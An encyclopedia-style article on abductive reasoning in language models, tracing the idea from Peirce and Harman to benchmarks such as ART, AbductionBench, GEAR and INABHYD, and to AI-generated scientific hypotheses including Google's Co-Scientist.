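# Abductive reasoning in large language models

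## What abduction is and how it became a test for language models

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. For example, a doctor reasons this way when she suspects a particular disease because of a patient's symptoms. The hypothesis may be false even if the observation is true. Since about 2020, researchers have been testing whether large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, can reason this way. The tests range from very short stories about everyday life to hypotheses that scientists then check in the laboratory. People who accept the same scores disagree about whether the models are inferring explanations or matching patterns.

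The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of coming into your kitchen one morning to find a plate, a cup, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton on the table. You conclude that a housemate made a midnight snack and was too tired to clear up. Nothing on the table guarantees this. A burglar might have stopped for a bite, or a housemate might have laid out the crockery to fool you, but those explanations are more contrived.

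Deduction in the same kitchen would look different. If everyone who eats there at night leaves crumbs, and your housemate ate there last night, then there must be crumbs: true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Induction works from observed frequencies. If the table was dirty on 19 of the last 20 Sundays, it will probably be dirty next Sunday, and you can infer that without any idea why. Abduction resembles induction in going beyond what the premises contain, but it rests on a judgment about what would explain what. It is also easy to overturn. A forced lock on the back door might make the burglar the better explanation, whereas no extra premise can undo a valid deduction. (Philosophers dispute the border with induction, and some treat induction as a special case of abduction.)

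Scientists also reason this way. In the nineteenth century, Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that an unseen eighth planet was the cause, and astronomers soon found Neptune.

### Generating explanations and choosing between them

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the word "abduction" and set out the inference in three steps. Someone observes a surprising fact. If a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be unsurprising. So there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Peirce deliberately kept this conclusion weak. In his account of inquiry, deduction then draws testable consequences from the hypothesis, and induction checks them.

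Peirce also held that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces new ideas, which is hard to reconcile with the three-line schema. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* relays Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that the hypothesis already appears in the second line, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference starts. The schema shows why a hypothesis deserves attention, but not how anyone arrives at one. Peirce attributed this to an instinct for guessing. In his example, a physicist who meets a new phenomenon could in principle attribute it to the planets, or to a magic word from the dowager empress of China, yet comes close to the right hypothesis within a dozen guesses.

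Gilbert Harman, another American philosopher, gave the idea its best-known modern form in 1965 under the name "inference to the best explanation". This means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Harman's conclusion is much stronger than Peirce's, since the reasoner infers that the hypothesis is true. The reasoner chooses between hypotheses by considering such things as which is simpler, explains more and is less ad hoc. Harman said little about where the rival hypotheses come from. Peter Lipton later addressed this by describing inference to the best explanation as a two-stage process in which a reasoner first generates candidate hypotheses and then selects among them. In *Explanatory Consolidation*, the philosopher Dellsén calls this model standard in the field.

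Most scholars read Peirce as describing hypothesis generation, which is producing candidate explanations, and Harman as describing hypothesis selection, which is choosing the best of them. Mohammadian argues in *Abduction* that Peirce's mature theory covers both forming and ranking hypotheses, although the ranking decides which hypothesis to test first, not which one to believe. For research on language models, the distinction between generation and selection matters more than its history. Asking whether models can do abduction means asking both whether they can produce explanations of their own and whether they can choose the best explanation from a set they are given.

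A system could be good at proposing explanations and poor at choosing among them, or the reverse. The choice also depends on which explanations were proposed. Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that a reasoner may choose faultlessly and still end up with "the best of a bad lot", because nobody had thought of the true explanation. A multiple-choice test hides this problem because its makers have already put a good explanation among the options. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 60 papers, traces some of the field's contradictory findings to studies that use "abduction" for different tasks. An earlier survey had ranked abduction as easier for language models than deduction or induction, while other researchers found models that were strong at deduction but struggled with abduction.

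### How ART was built

Computer scientists worked on abduction for decades before language models, mostly in formal logic, where a program searches for facts that would let it derive an observation from a set of rules. Everyday explanations are hard to capture this way. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), a paper for the 2020 ICLR machine learning conference, introduced the first large test of abduction in ordinary language. Its dataset, ART, contains about 20,000 pairs of story observations and more than 200,000 written explanations. It supports a selection task, αNLI, in which a system picks the more plausible of two explanations, and a generation task, αNLG, in which a system writes its own explanation.

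ART takes its observations from five-sentence stories that Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) collected for *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*. They paid online workers to write about ordinary events, with a definite beginning and ending and something happening in between. ART keeps the first sentence as the first observation, O₁, and the last as the second observation, O₂, and drops the middle. In the ART paper's opening example, Jenny cleans the house and goes to work with a window slightly open (O₁), then comes home to a mess (O₂). A break-in by a thief would explain the mess.

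Bhagavatula and colleagues then hired two groups of crowdworkers. The first group saw both observations and wrote what had happened in between, in fewer than ten words and as simply as if telling a child. Five people wrote explanations for each pair. The second group saw the whole story with one of these explanations in place and made a small edit to the explanation so that the story became unlikely or inconsistent. The limit for these edits is given as five words in the paper's main text and four in its appendix. In the training data, each pair of observations has about four plausible explanations and nine implausible ones.

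The bad explanations were made by editing the good ones, as a precaution against artifacts, which are unintended cues in a test item that reveal the answer without the intended reasoning. Such cues had recently been found in an earlier test built on the same collection of stories, which asked systems to pick the right ending from two. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier on the endings alone, and it chose correctly 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points short of the best system then known. People wrote differently when they had to write a wrong ending, using slightly shorter sentences, fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". An edited explanation keeps most of the original's wording, so it is less likely to contain cues of this kind.

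The surplus of explanations made a second precaution possible, adversarial filtering, in which an algorithm uses a model's answers to choose harder test items. The model was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In each of 50 rounds, the algorithm split the items at random into two parts, trained BERT on one part and ran it on the other. When BERT favored the right explanation, the algorithm could replace the pair with another from the same story's pool on which BERT favored the right explanation less or favored the wrong one. The algorithm replaced nearly every item that BERT got right in the first rounds, but only about one in five by the last rounds, which let the dataset stabilize. BERT scored over 88% before filtering and about 20 points lower afterward.

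### The probabilities behind the choice

To compare ways of using the two observations, Bhagavatula and colleagues wrote the selection task as a problem in probability. The best explanation h is the one that is most probable given both observations, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(h | O₁)

The last factor is the probability of the explanation given only the first observation. The factor before it is the probability of the second observation given the explanation and the first observation. The sign ∝ means "proportional to" and is used because the formula omits a divisor. The divisor is the same for both explanations, so omitting it doesn't change which one is more probable.

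In αNLI, the "best" explanation is the most probable one, and an explanation gets no extra credit for being simple or far-reaching. This design adopts one position, for the purposes of the test, on a question philosophers have not settled. Harman thought inference to the best explanation was a basic form of reasoning that does not reduce to any other, while Lipton suggested treating it as a rule of thumb that approximates good probabilistic reasoning.

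A cheaper model, the "linear chain", assumes that the first observation has no further influence on the second once the explanation is in place. It replaces P(O₂ | h, O₁) with P(O₂ | h):

P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h) × P(h | O₁)

A story in the paper shows what this loses. Carl goes to the store desperately searching for flour tortillas for a recipe and leaves very frustrated. Either the cashier was rude, or the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones.

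Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose P(h | O₁) is 0.05 for both explanations, since neither is likely on a given trip. If a shopper's errand is unknown, a rude cashier might cause frustration with probability 0.6, and a gap on the tortilla shelf with probability 0.2. The linear chain multiplies each figure by 0.05, giving 0.030 for the cashier and 0.010 for the tortillas, so it favors the cashier three to one. The full model takes Carl's errand into account. The cashier's figure stays at 0.6, but missing flour tortillas would now almost certainly frustrate Carl, say with probability 0.9. The products are 0.030 for the cashier and 0.045 for the tortillas, so the full model favors the tortillas. The ranking changes because the tortilla figure rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and only a model that uses the explanation and both observations together can make that adjustment.

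The researchers trained BERT further on ART and built each assumption into the input the network received, rather than having it calculate with figures like these. One version received only the explanations, and two others each received the explanations and one observation. The linear chain version scored how well an explanation fit each observation separately, then added the scores. The full version processed the explanation and both observations together.

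### What the models of 2019 could do

The scores that follow are of historical interest, since BERT and the early GPT models were small by today's standards. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a sample of 50 ART items in late 2026. When answering directly, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 88.0% and Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 94.0%.

In 2019 the best model reached 68.9% on αNLI, where guessing gives about 50%. People reached 91.4% when each item was decided by majority vote among several crowdworkers (three according to the main text, seven according to the appendix). The human score measures agreement with the gold explanation, the answer that a benchmark treats as correct, which here is whatever the first group of writers supplied. It also shows that filtering had not made the items unintelligible.

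Skill at entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, did not transfer to αNLI. One network scored 88.9% on an entailment test but only 58.8% on αNLI after retraining. More training data of the same kind also looked unlikely to help, since BERT's accuracy levelled off after about 10,000 training items.

Bhagavatula and colleagues also tried OpenAI's first GPT model in place of BERT as the opponent in the filtering, which produced a second version of the test. The scores of the BERT variants on both versions, in per cent, were these:

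| What BERT saw | Final ART, filtered with BERT | Trial version, filtered with GPT |
|---|---|---|
| The two explanations only | 59.5 | 55.9 |
| Explanations and first observation | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| Explanations and second observation | 66.6 | 68.1 |
| Both observations, scored separately (linear chain) | 68.9 | 65.3 |
| Both observations, read together (full model) | 68.6 | 72.0 |

In the top row, BERT saw only the explanations, with no observations to explain, yet it beat chance by more than nine points. Simpler methods had stayed near 50%, which Bhagavatula and colleagues took as a sign that the dataset was free of simple artifacts. They may have been right, but BERT could find subtler patterns. Some of these may be legitimate, because certain events are more common than others whatever the story, and some may be left over from the way people edit sentences. When BERT was also given the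 second observation, it came within 2.3 points of the best score without reading how the story began. Researchers disagree about what such partial-input success implies about reasoning.

The bottom two rows matter more for the tortilla argument. If αNLI requires a system to weigh both observations together, the full model should beat the linear chain. On the final dataset, the full model scored 68.6% and the linear chain 68.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. (The paper's text attributes the 68.9% to the full model, but its results table lists it under the linear chain.) On the version filtered with GPT, the full model scored clearly higher, at 72.0% against 65.3%.

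Bhagavatula and colleagues convincingly attribute the difference to the filter. The final filtering used the full BERT model as the opponent and removed items it got right, whether it had solved them through a stray cue or by connecting Carl's errand with his mood. GPT was affected in the same way, scoring 52.6% when it served as the opponent and 63.1% on the version filtered with BERT. The full BERT model's score on the final dataset therefore understates how well it could do with stories in general, and its lack of advantage over the linear chain is weak evidence that reading the observations together is useless.

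An analysis of 1,000 test items gives the tortilla argument a little more support. Crowdworkers marked where each implausible explanation went wrong. In 32.5% of the items it did not fit the first observation, and in 45.3% it did not lead to the second. In the remaining 22.2% the story was coherent, but the gold explanation was better. These items come closest in ART to a real choice between competing explanations. They were also the hardest for BERT. The full model scored 62.5% on them and the linear chain 58.5%, but with about 222 such items, that gap is only about nine answers.

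BERT's accuracy also varied with subject matter. It scored 72.6% on items with emotional vocabulary, 65.4% on items about where things are, and 56.8% on items with numbers, compared with 88.6% for people on the numerical items. Only 44 items involved numbers, so the scores for that group are rough. The researchers suggested that stories about feelings contain strong verbal cues that a model trained on text can pick up.

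For the generation task, the researchers trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on ART to write an explanation from the two observations. They also tried adding common sense from COMeT, a second model that had learned everyday if-then knowledge, such as what a person probably wants after a given event. Crowdworkers then judged whether each explanation accounted for the observations. They accepted 42% of the explanations from GPT-2 alone, 38% when COMeT's inferences were added as text, and 45%, the best result for a model, when they were added as numerical representations. They accepted 96% of the explanations written by people.

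The researchers called αNLG significantly harder than αNLI, and the gaps to human performance support this. Models trailed people by 51 points on αNLG and by 22.5 on αNLI. These gaps are a fairer comparison than the raw scores of 45% on αNLG and 68.9% on αNLI, because a coin toss earns 50% on αNLI, while random words would earn close to nothing on αNLG. However, αNLG covers only part of what Peirce had in mind. A system needs to produce only one acceptable sentence, and nobody checks whether it could have thought of a better explanation or of several different ones.

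Generated explanations were also hard to grade. The researchers tried automatic measures that compare a new explanation with existing ones, but two equally good explanations of Jenny's messy house can share hardly any words. On BLEU, which counts shared runs of words on a scale from 0 to 100, the best GPT-2 system scored 3.0. Explanations written by people scored only 8.3, although the crowdworkers had accepted 96% of them.

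## Choosing, inventing and revising explanations in the tests of 2026

By 2026 researchers had published dozens of tests of abduction, with quite different tasks. In DDXPlus, a medical dataset, a system ranks possible diagnoses for a patient. In ProofWriter, it supplies a missing fact that would let a conclusion follow from a set of rules. Salimi and colleagues' survey sorts the literature by whether a test involves hypothesis selection, hypothesis generation or both, and also reports their own experiment using the same division.

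They gave nine datasets to eleven models, from a small one with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each dataset had one fixed prompt that asked for an answer directly. Four of the selection tests also had human scores, in per cent:

| Test | What the system reads | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Two sentences from an everyday story | 87.2 (GPT-4o and GPT-5.4) | 91.4 |
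| e-CARE | A short everyday event | 88.0 (GPT-5.4) | 92.0 |
| True Detective | A detective puzzle | 42.9 (GPT-5.4) | 47.0 |
| MuSR | A long murder mystery | 68.0 (GPT-4o) | 92.1 |

On the two short tests, the best models scored within about four points of people. MuSR was much harder for the models. It offers two suspects, so a score of 68.0% is only 18 points above chance. The human figure for True Detective is an average, and the best human solvers get more than 80% of the puzzles right.

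Salimi and colleagues also pooled accuracy figures from three earlier studies that tested several kinds of reasoning. Median accuracy was 80.0% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. This is weak evidence that abduction is harder than deduction, because the studies used different datasets for each kind of reasoning and nobody had matched them for difficulty.

### Short stories are no longer a hard test

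A team overlapping with the survey's released AbductionBench, which combines 27 datasets from ten subject areas, in late 2026. Salimi and colleagues used it to test eight language models on 50 items from each dataset. Some scores surpassed those in the survey. The best direct-answer score on True Detective was 73.3%, far above the average human solver's, although the sample was small and the puzzles had been public since 2023.

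When the models wrote out reasoning steps before answering (chain of thought), GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy on ART selection went from 88.0% to 93.3%, and Gemini-3.8-Flash's went from 94.0% to 93.3%. The test had only 50 stories, each worth two points, which is too few to rank these scores against the human 91.4%. A score of 88.0% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 76% to 94%, and 94.0% with one from about 84% to 98%. The human figure lies inside both ranges. The researchers ran each item three times, which evens out randomness in the models' answers but doesn't add any stories. ART has also been public since 2019, so its stories and answers may have been in the models' training data.

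AbductionBench also tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI product that, unlike the usual language model, returns a choice and a set of probabilities and writes no text. Jev scored 86.7% on ART and 88.0% on e-CARE, close to the best language models. It scored 36.0% on True Detective, about half the best model's score, and 50.7% on DiagnosisArena, a set of long medical cases, where the best model scored 74.7%. TypeSafe AI has not disclosed how Jev works, so the comparison is weak evidence about mechanisms. But it suggests that picking between two explanations for a pair of sentences is much less demanding than weighing many scattered clues, and that a high score on ART is a poor predictor of performance on the longer task.

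### Is inventing an explanation harder than choosing one?

The average score across all systems in AbductionBench is much lower when they write an explanation than when they choose one, falling from 84.5% to 38.2% on ART and from 82.8% to 47.5% on e-CARE. Salimi and colleagues conclude that proposing an explanation is harder than recognizing one. They are probably right, but the raw gap of 46 points on ART overstates the difference.

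Part of it comes from guessing, which earns 50% on ART selection and almost nothing on generation. One way to correct for this is to ask how far a score has moved from chance toward perfection:

(84.5 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.69

It is therefore fairer to compare 69% with 38.2%, a gap of 31 points. The same correction reduces the e-CARE gap from 35 points to 18.

The rest of the difficulty is in the grading. AbductionBench uses an LLM judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which compares each free-text answer with one gold explanation and marks it correct or incorrect. If the gold explanation for Jenny's messy house is a thief and a model answers that a raccoon climbed in through the window, a judge looking for the same explanation would mark the answer wrong, even though it explains the mess well.

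The survey graded the same task differently and got very different results. GPT-5.4 wrote a valid explanation for 94.0% of the ART items, and in head-to-head comparisons an LLM judge preferred its explanation to the human one 71.3% of the time. The models differ, and the 38.2% is an average that includes some very small ones. "Valid" is also a lenient standard, requiring only that the answer has the right form and does what the task asks. Still, scores on this task depend heavily on what the grader counts as correct.

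Researchers could fairly easily estimate how much of the gap comes from grading by submitting ART's spare human-written explanations to the same judge. If these also scored around 40%, grading would explain most of the gap. Salimi and colleagues read random samples of the judge's verdicts and adjusted its instructions, but they acknowledge not evaluating the judge systematically.

DDXPlus gives better evidence of a real gap, because a disease has a name that a grader can check. In the survey, GPT-5.4 put the right disease among its top three 98.7% of the time when it ranked diagnoses from a list, but only 63.0% of the time when it had to name them itself. Some of this drop also comes from the format, since a list rules out many wrong answers in advance, but a doctor doesn't get that help with a real patient.

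Scores also depend a good deal on how tightly the task constrains the answer. GPT-5.4 scored 99.6% on AbductionRules, where the missing piece is short and the rules nearly determine it, but only 21.5% on ProofWriter, where several different missing facts may be plausible.

Writing out reasoning does not reliably help models generate explanations. It raised the score of the small model Qwen-3.5-4B from 13.3% to 68.0% on NeuLR, a set of formal logic problems in which the explanation has to be derived by linking premises. But it lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's score from 76.7% to 64.7% on a materials science test in which models have to supply mechanisms. Longer chains of thought were also associated with lower accuracy, but length may not be the cause, since harder items probably produce longer chains.

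### Scoring explanations without a gold answer

In *GEAR*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to gold answers altogether, because observations usually fit more than one hypothesis and a benchmark that picks one marks the others wrong. In one of their examples, an unknown rule turns 1, 10 and 100 each into 1. The rule might reverse the digits, divide the number by itself, or always give 1. All three fit, but they give different results on new inputs. Given 20, the reversing rule gives 2 and the others give 1. Given 0, the dividing rule is undefined.

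The researchers asked nine models for hypotheses about 1,500 puzzles of this general type. Each hypothesis was a short program, so a computer could check its predictions exactly. The models produced 50,340 hypotheses, and 17,835 of them fit every observation the models had seen. He et al. estimate that scoring by gold answers labels around 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as incorrect.

The models saw only one to four observations per puzzle, so several hypotheses could often fit. A hypothesis that fits those observations and fails on further ones was reasonable to propose but is still false. The 80% figure therefore shows that finding the gold answer is partly luck when there is so little evidence, not that benchmarks reject good final answers at that rate.

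GEAR instead scores a whole set of hypotheses for consistency, generalizability and diversity. Consistency is whether a hypothesis fits the observations. Generalizability is the share of a pool of new inputs for which a hypothesis makes a definite prediction, so a rule that merely memorizes the examples scores poorly. Diversity is how much the hypotheses disagree about the new inputs, and GEAR measures it in two ways.

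Suppose one hypothesis predicts 1, 2 and 3 for the new inputs 0, 1 and 2, and another predicts 1, 2 and 2. Together they make four distinct predictions for three inputs, so the average number of distinct predictions per input, which the researchers call γ, is 4/3. If the two hypotheses agreed on every input, γ would be 1. The other measure, β, is the proportion of distinct predictions that the two hypotheses do not share. They share two of the four, so β is 1 − 2/4 = 1/2. With more than two hypotheses, β is the average over all pairs.

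By these measures, models with around 70 billion parameters produced consistent hypotheses only about 20% of the time, and larger models' hypotheses were not noticeably more diverse than those of smaller models. The models date from 2025 or earlier. In pairs of consistent hypotheses, the one with the higher GEAR score was usually more likely to fit observations the researchers had held back.

None of GEAR's scores measures plausibility, so a model could raise its diversity score with contrived rules that happen to fit. The method also requires working out exactly what each hypothesis predicts, which is easy when the hypothesis is a program but very hard when it is a sentence like "a thief broke in". He and colleagues accept that extending GEAR to ordinary language depends on better tools for this step. For now, researchers have to rely on human or LLM judges for stories like Jenny's.

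### Revising a first guess

A good reasoner should change explanations when the evidence changes. Most benchmarks cannot test this because they present all the evidence at once. Salimi and colleagues adapted AthenaBench, a set of cases in which a system must identify the hacking group behind malicious activity. They released 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and asked after each turn which group was responsible.

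In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same culprit at every turn. Only seven episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. Gemini-3.8-Flash was right 40% of the time after the first turn and 44% after the last, and GPT-5.6-Luna went from 24% to 30%. The other six models were as accurate after the last turn as after the first. Frequent changes did not help the smallest model, which changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and never reached the right one.

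Salimi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, meaning that the models stuck with an explanation they formed from the first evidence. Correct first answers don't explain the persistence, because the models had plenty of room to improve, but there are other possible reasons. A model that knows little about a hacking group will not name it, however much evidence it sees, and the later evidence may not have distinguished well between groups. AbductionBench reports AthenaBench scores only for the turn-by-turn version. If the same models did much better when they saw all the evidence at once, anchoring would be the more likely explanation.

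None of the eight models was among the strongest available in late 2026. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning for these episodes, except in Gemini-3.8-Flash, which only allows it to be set to a minimum. The result may therefore not apply to the best models when they have time to reason.

*Do You Get the Hint?* by Gevers and Daelemans gives some independent support. They had models play Concept, a board game in which players guess a word from a series of hints. People succeed more than 90% of the time, but no model exceeded 40%. The models had trouble correcting their first hypotheses as more hints came in. They also misread what the other players were trying to convey, so failure to revise explains only part of the gap.

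Models did no better when they could choose what evidence to collect. AbductionBench includes tasks in which a model questions a simulated patient or investigates a fault in a cloud computing system. The best model found the cause 10.0% of the time on the cloud task. Only 35% of episodes across the interactive tasks began with a question or action that a judge considered relevant to the correct answer. Models reached the correct answer in 39.7% of those episodes and 16.6% of the rest. A relevant first step may help, or a model that already understands the case may ask better questions and give better answers.

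### Simple explanations in invented worlds

ART gives no extra credit for a simple explanation, but *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) mainly measures simplicity. Its dataset, INABHYD, tests parsimony, which means explaining the observations with as few and as general hypotheses as possible. The items describe worlds made of invented categories, so memorized facts about real ones cannot help.

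In one item, gergits are a kind of dalpist. Dalpists are brown and liquid, and gergits are also rainy. Pamela is rainy, liquid and brown. The simplest explanation is that Pamela is a gergit, which accounts for all three observations. Other items require a general rule, such as that all dalpists are rainy, and harder ones require several hypotheses together. A program builds each world as a tree of categories and subcategories, hides some facts and generates observations that a solver could use to recover them.

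Sun and Saparov score the answers in three ways. An answer is weakly correct if its hypotheses explain all the observations, and strongly correct if they exactly match the hidden facts. Simply repeating that Pamela is rainy, liquid and brown would be weakly correct, since each statement trivially explains itself. The quality score measures how far an answer is from the simplest one. If H is the set of hypotheses in the answer, H* is the set of hidden facts, and n(h) is the number of times hypothesis h is used in proving the observations, then:

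q(H) = (average of n(h) over H) / (average of n(h) over H*)

The score is zero if the answer leaves any observation unexplained.

The paper gives an example with real animals. The hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. The proofs use each fact three times, which makes nine uses in all. Suppose a model gets the first two right but replaces the rule about rodents with separate rules about rats and squirrels, and adds that all cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses explain everything, and the proofs use them 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, or ten times in all. The quality score divides the average number of uses per hypothesis by the average for the hidden facts, which gives (10/5) / (9/3) = 2/3, or about 0.67. The model loses a third of the marks because it uses five hypotheses where three would be enough.

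With a single hidden fact and the smallest worlds, every model scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. Scores fell as the trees grew taller. When there were several hidden facts, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% between trees of height one and height two for every model except GPT-4o. Having more facts to find explains only a small part of this drop, because the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. A model that found each fact independently and got all three right 80% of the time would still score about 77% with 3.5 facts. The structure of the larger world must also have made the task harder, which is Sun and Saparov's explanation too.

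At height four, where the average world has about 47 stated facts and 6.6 hidden ones, every model still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but quality scores were extremely low. The most common error at every height was adding hypotheses that the category tree already made redundant. Showing the models eight solved examples from worlds of the same height improved strong accuracy and quality in the larger worlds.

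GPT-5.4 and o3, two OpenAI models trained to reason before answering, beat the older Llama3-70B at every height. Their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect in the smaller worlds, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the worlds grew. So the stronger models had largely learned to find an explanation that works, but were much less reliable at finding the simplest one.

Whether that is a fault depends partly on how much one values simplicity. Sun and Saparov justify the quality score by assuming that theories with fewer assumptions are more probable. In some items, the score rewards a bold generalization. When three dalpists are rainy, the expected answer is that all dalpists are rainy, but a cautious reasoner might want to see more dalpists first.

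The paper concludes that models fail to match "human-level parsimony", but it does not measure how parsimonious people are. For each of 100 questions, three annotators with graduate degrees in science or engineering picked which of three supplied hypotheses explained the observations best and most concisely. The quality score agreed with the majority choice 79% of the time, against 33.3% for random picking. This is decent evidence that the score tracks what people mean by a concise explanation, though the instructions had told the annotators to prefer concise ones. The annotators never had to produce hypotheses themselves, as the models did, and people might also propose unnecessary ones when given 47 facts about invented things such as gergits and dalpists.

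### Noticing a change and finding its cause

Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, also used formal systems, but they separated noticing that something needs explaining from explaining it. In their test, Elenchos, a model receives a reference system, such as the lambda calculus (a small set of rules for defining and applying functions), and a second version in which one or more rules may have been altered. The model has to decide whether anything has changed and, if so, which alterations account for the difference in behavior.

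Models often recognized that a system had been altered but struggled to identify the alteration. Some of this gap is to be expected, because a single wrong output can prove that a rule has changed, while identifying the change requires ruling out every other change that could have produced the same output. But as Salimi and colleagues point out, Elenchos draws its alterations from a fixed list, so the models had to select an explanation rather than invent one. Since they still struggled, the difficulty of abduction cannot lie only in thinking up hypotheses.

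Performance dropped substantially when several altered rules interacted, and models then often found only some of them. Giving the models more room to reason before answering brought only modest improvements, though Steiglechner and colleagues describe that evidence as preliminary.

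## Scientific hypotheses judged by experts and tested in laboratories

A scientific idea may propose something to try, such as a new way of prompting a model to reduce its mistakes. It may also explain an observation, as in the abductive hypothesis that an unseen planet is pulling Uranus off course. Both kinds of idea take knowledge of a field and a sense of what is plausible, but a proposal doesn't have to explain anything. The most careful comparison of scientific ideas from models and experts used research proposals, so success in it is only indirect evidence about abduction.

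### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 natural language processing researchers. Forty-nine of them each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as reducing bias or improving their math. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics after a search for related papers. The team used a language model to rewrite all the proposals in the same style, and 79 reviewers (24 of whom had also written proposals) scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written which.

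The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores, 4.85 and 4.68, did not differ significantly. The experts probably did not submit their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 thought of theirs on the spot. On average, the experts placed their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas.

In the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had 43 other researchers carry out these ideas. The team randomly assigned each person one idea, 24 from the model and 19 from experts. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper, and 58 reviewers then scored the results blind. The average scores for the same ideas before and after were these:

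| Measure | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas fell significantly more than the experts' ideas on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 ideas those final differences were not significant.

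Some of the fall may be due to chance. The model's ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness, but the 24 that people carried out had averaged 6.0, so they would probably have scored lower on a second rating anyway. This could explain at most about half a point of the 1.9-point fall. The experts' ideas that were carried out had happened to score slightly low, which might account for another 0.3 points of the difference between the groups. More than half of the difference would still be unexplained.

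The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed an idea would work when they scored it. Afterward, they could see when a method hardly beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. Scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, so even experts were poor at predicting from a proposal how the research would turn out.

Both studies used the same ideas, from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By December 2026 that model was far behind the best ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can propose. The difficulty of judging an untested idea depends much less on which model proposed it.

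### How Co-Scientist produces and ranks hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) describes Co-Scientist, a Google system designed to produce hypotheses that scientists can test. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, and several "agents" work on it in a loop. The agents are instances of Google's Gemini 2.0 model with different instructions.

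The first agent searches for papers, summarizes them and writes an initial set of hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts.

A second agent begins the selection by criticizing the hypotheses. It discards obviously flawed ones, searches the literature for evidence and earlier versions of the same idea, and breaks each hypothesis into assumptions that it checks separately. One of its checks, the "observation review", closely resembles inference to the best explanation. The agent looks for earlier experimental results and assesses whether the new hypothesis would explain them better than existing explanations do, though this check often finds nothing important.

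The surviving hypotheses then enter a tournament that uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each starts at 1,200 points and gains or loses points in head-to-head comparisons judged by Gemini. For the top-ranked hypotheses, Gemini picks the winner after a simulated debate about novelty, correctness and testability. This is also selection, but it is closer to Peirce's version than to Harman's, because the ranking serves mainly to identify which hypotheses are worth testing.

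Another agent generates new versions of the leading hypotheses by combining them, simplifying them or filling gaps in their reasoning. The new versions compete against the originals instead of replacing them, so a bad revision cannot displace a good original. A further agent summarizes recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

Over 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose as the system spent more time computing. Gottweis and colleagues treat this as a sign of improving quality, but the ratings are Gemini's judgments of its own hypotheses. Human experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

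### Drugs for leukemia and liver fibrosis

Laboratory tests are better evidence than expert judgments, because their results don't depend on how persuasive a hypothesis sounds. Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates to test, and three of the five inhibited leukemia cells.

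Some of these were not very new. The most potent, binimetinib, had already been through a clinical trial in patients with advanced leukemia, with limited success. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in treatment instead.

The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukemia. Experts again chose three to test, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. Potency is usually measured by the concentration that produces half the maximum inhibition, so a lower figure means a more potent drug. For KIRA6, this concentration was 10 nanomolar in one line of leukemia cells and 180 in a line of non-leukemia cells, so the leukemia cells were 18 times as sensitive. In the other three leukemia lines, it was 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. The drug was therefore only slightly more potent against the first of these three than against the non-leukemia cells, and less potent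 against the other two.

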